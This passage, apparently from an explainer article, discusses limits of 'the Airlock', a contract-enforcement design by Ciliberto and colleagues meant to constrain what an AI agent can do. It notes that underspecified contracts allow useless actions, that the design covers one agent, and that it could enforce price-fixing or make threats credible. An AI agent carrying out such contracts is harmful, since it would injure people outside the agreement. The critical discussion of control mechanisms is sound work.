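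The contract must also express what the parties want. One that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, even if the action would be harmless. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet measured how often these problems would arise or what the system would cost to run, and their design covers only one agent under one contract.

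The Airlock also does not protect people outside the agreement. It would enforce a contract to fix prices as reliably as one to book a hotel, and it could make threats more credible. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts might need outside approval or public disclosure before an Airlock enforces them, but they leave open who should decide.
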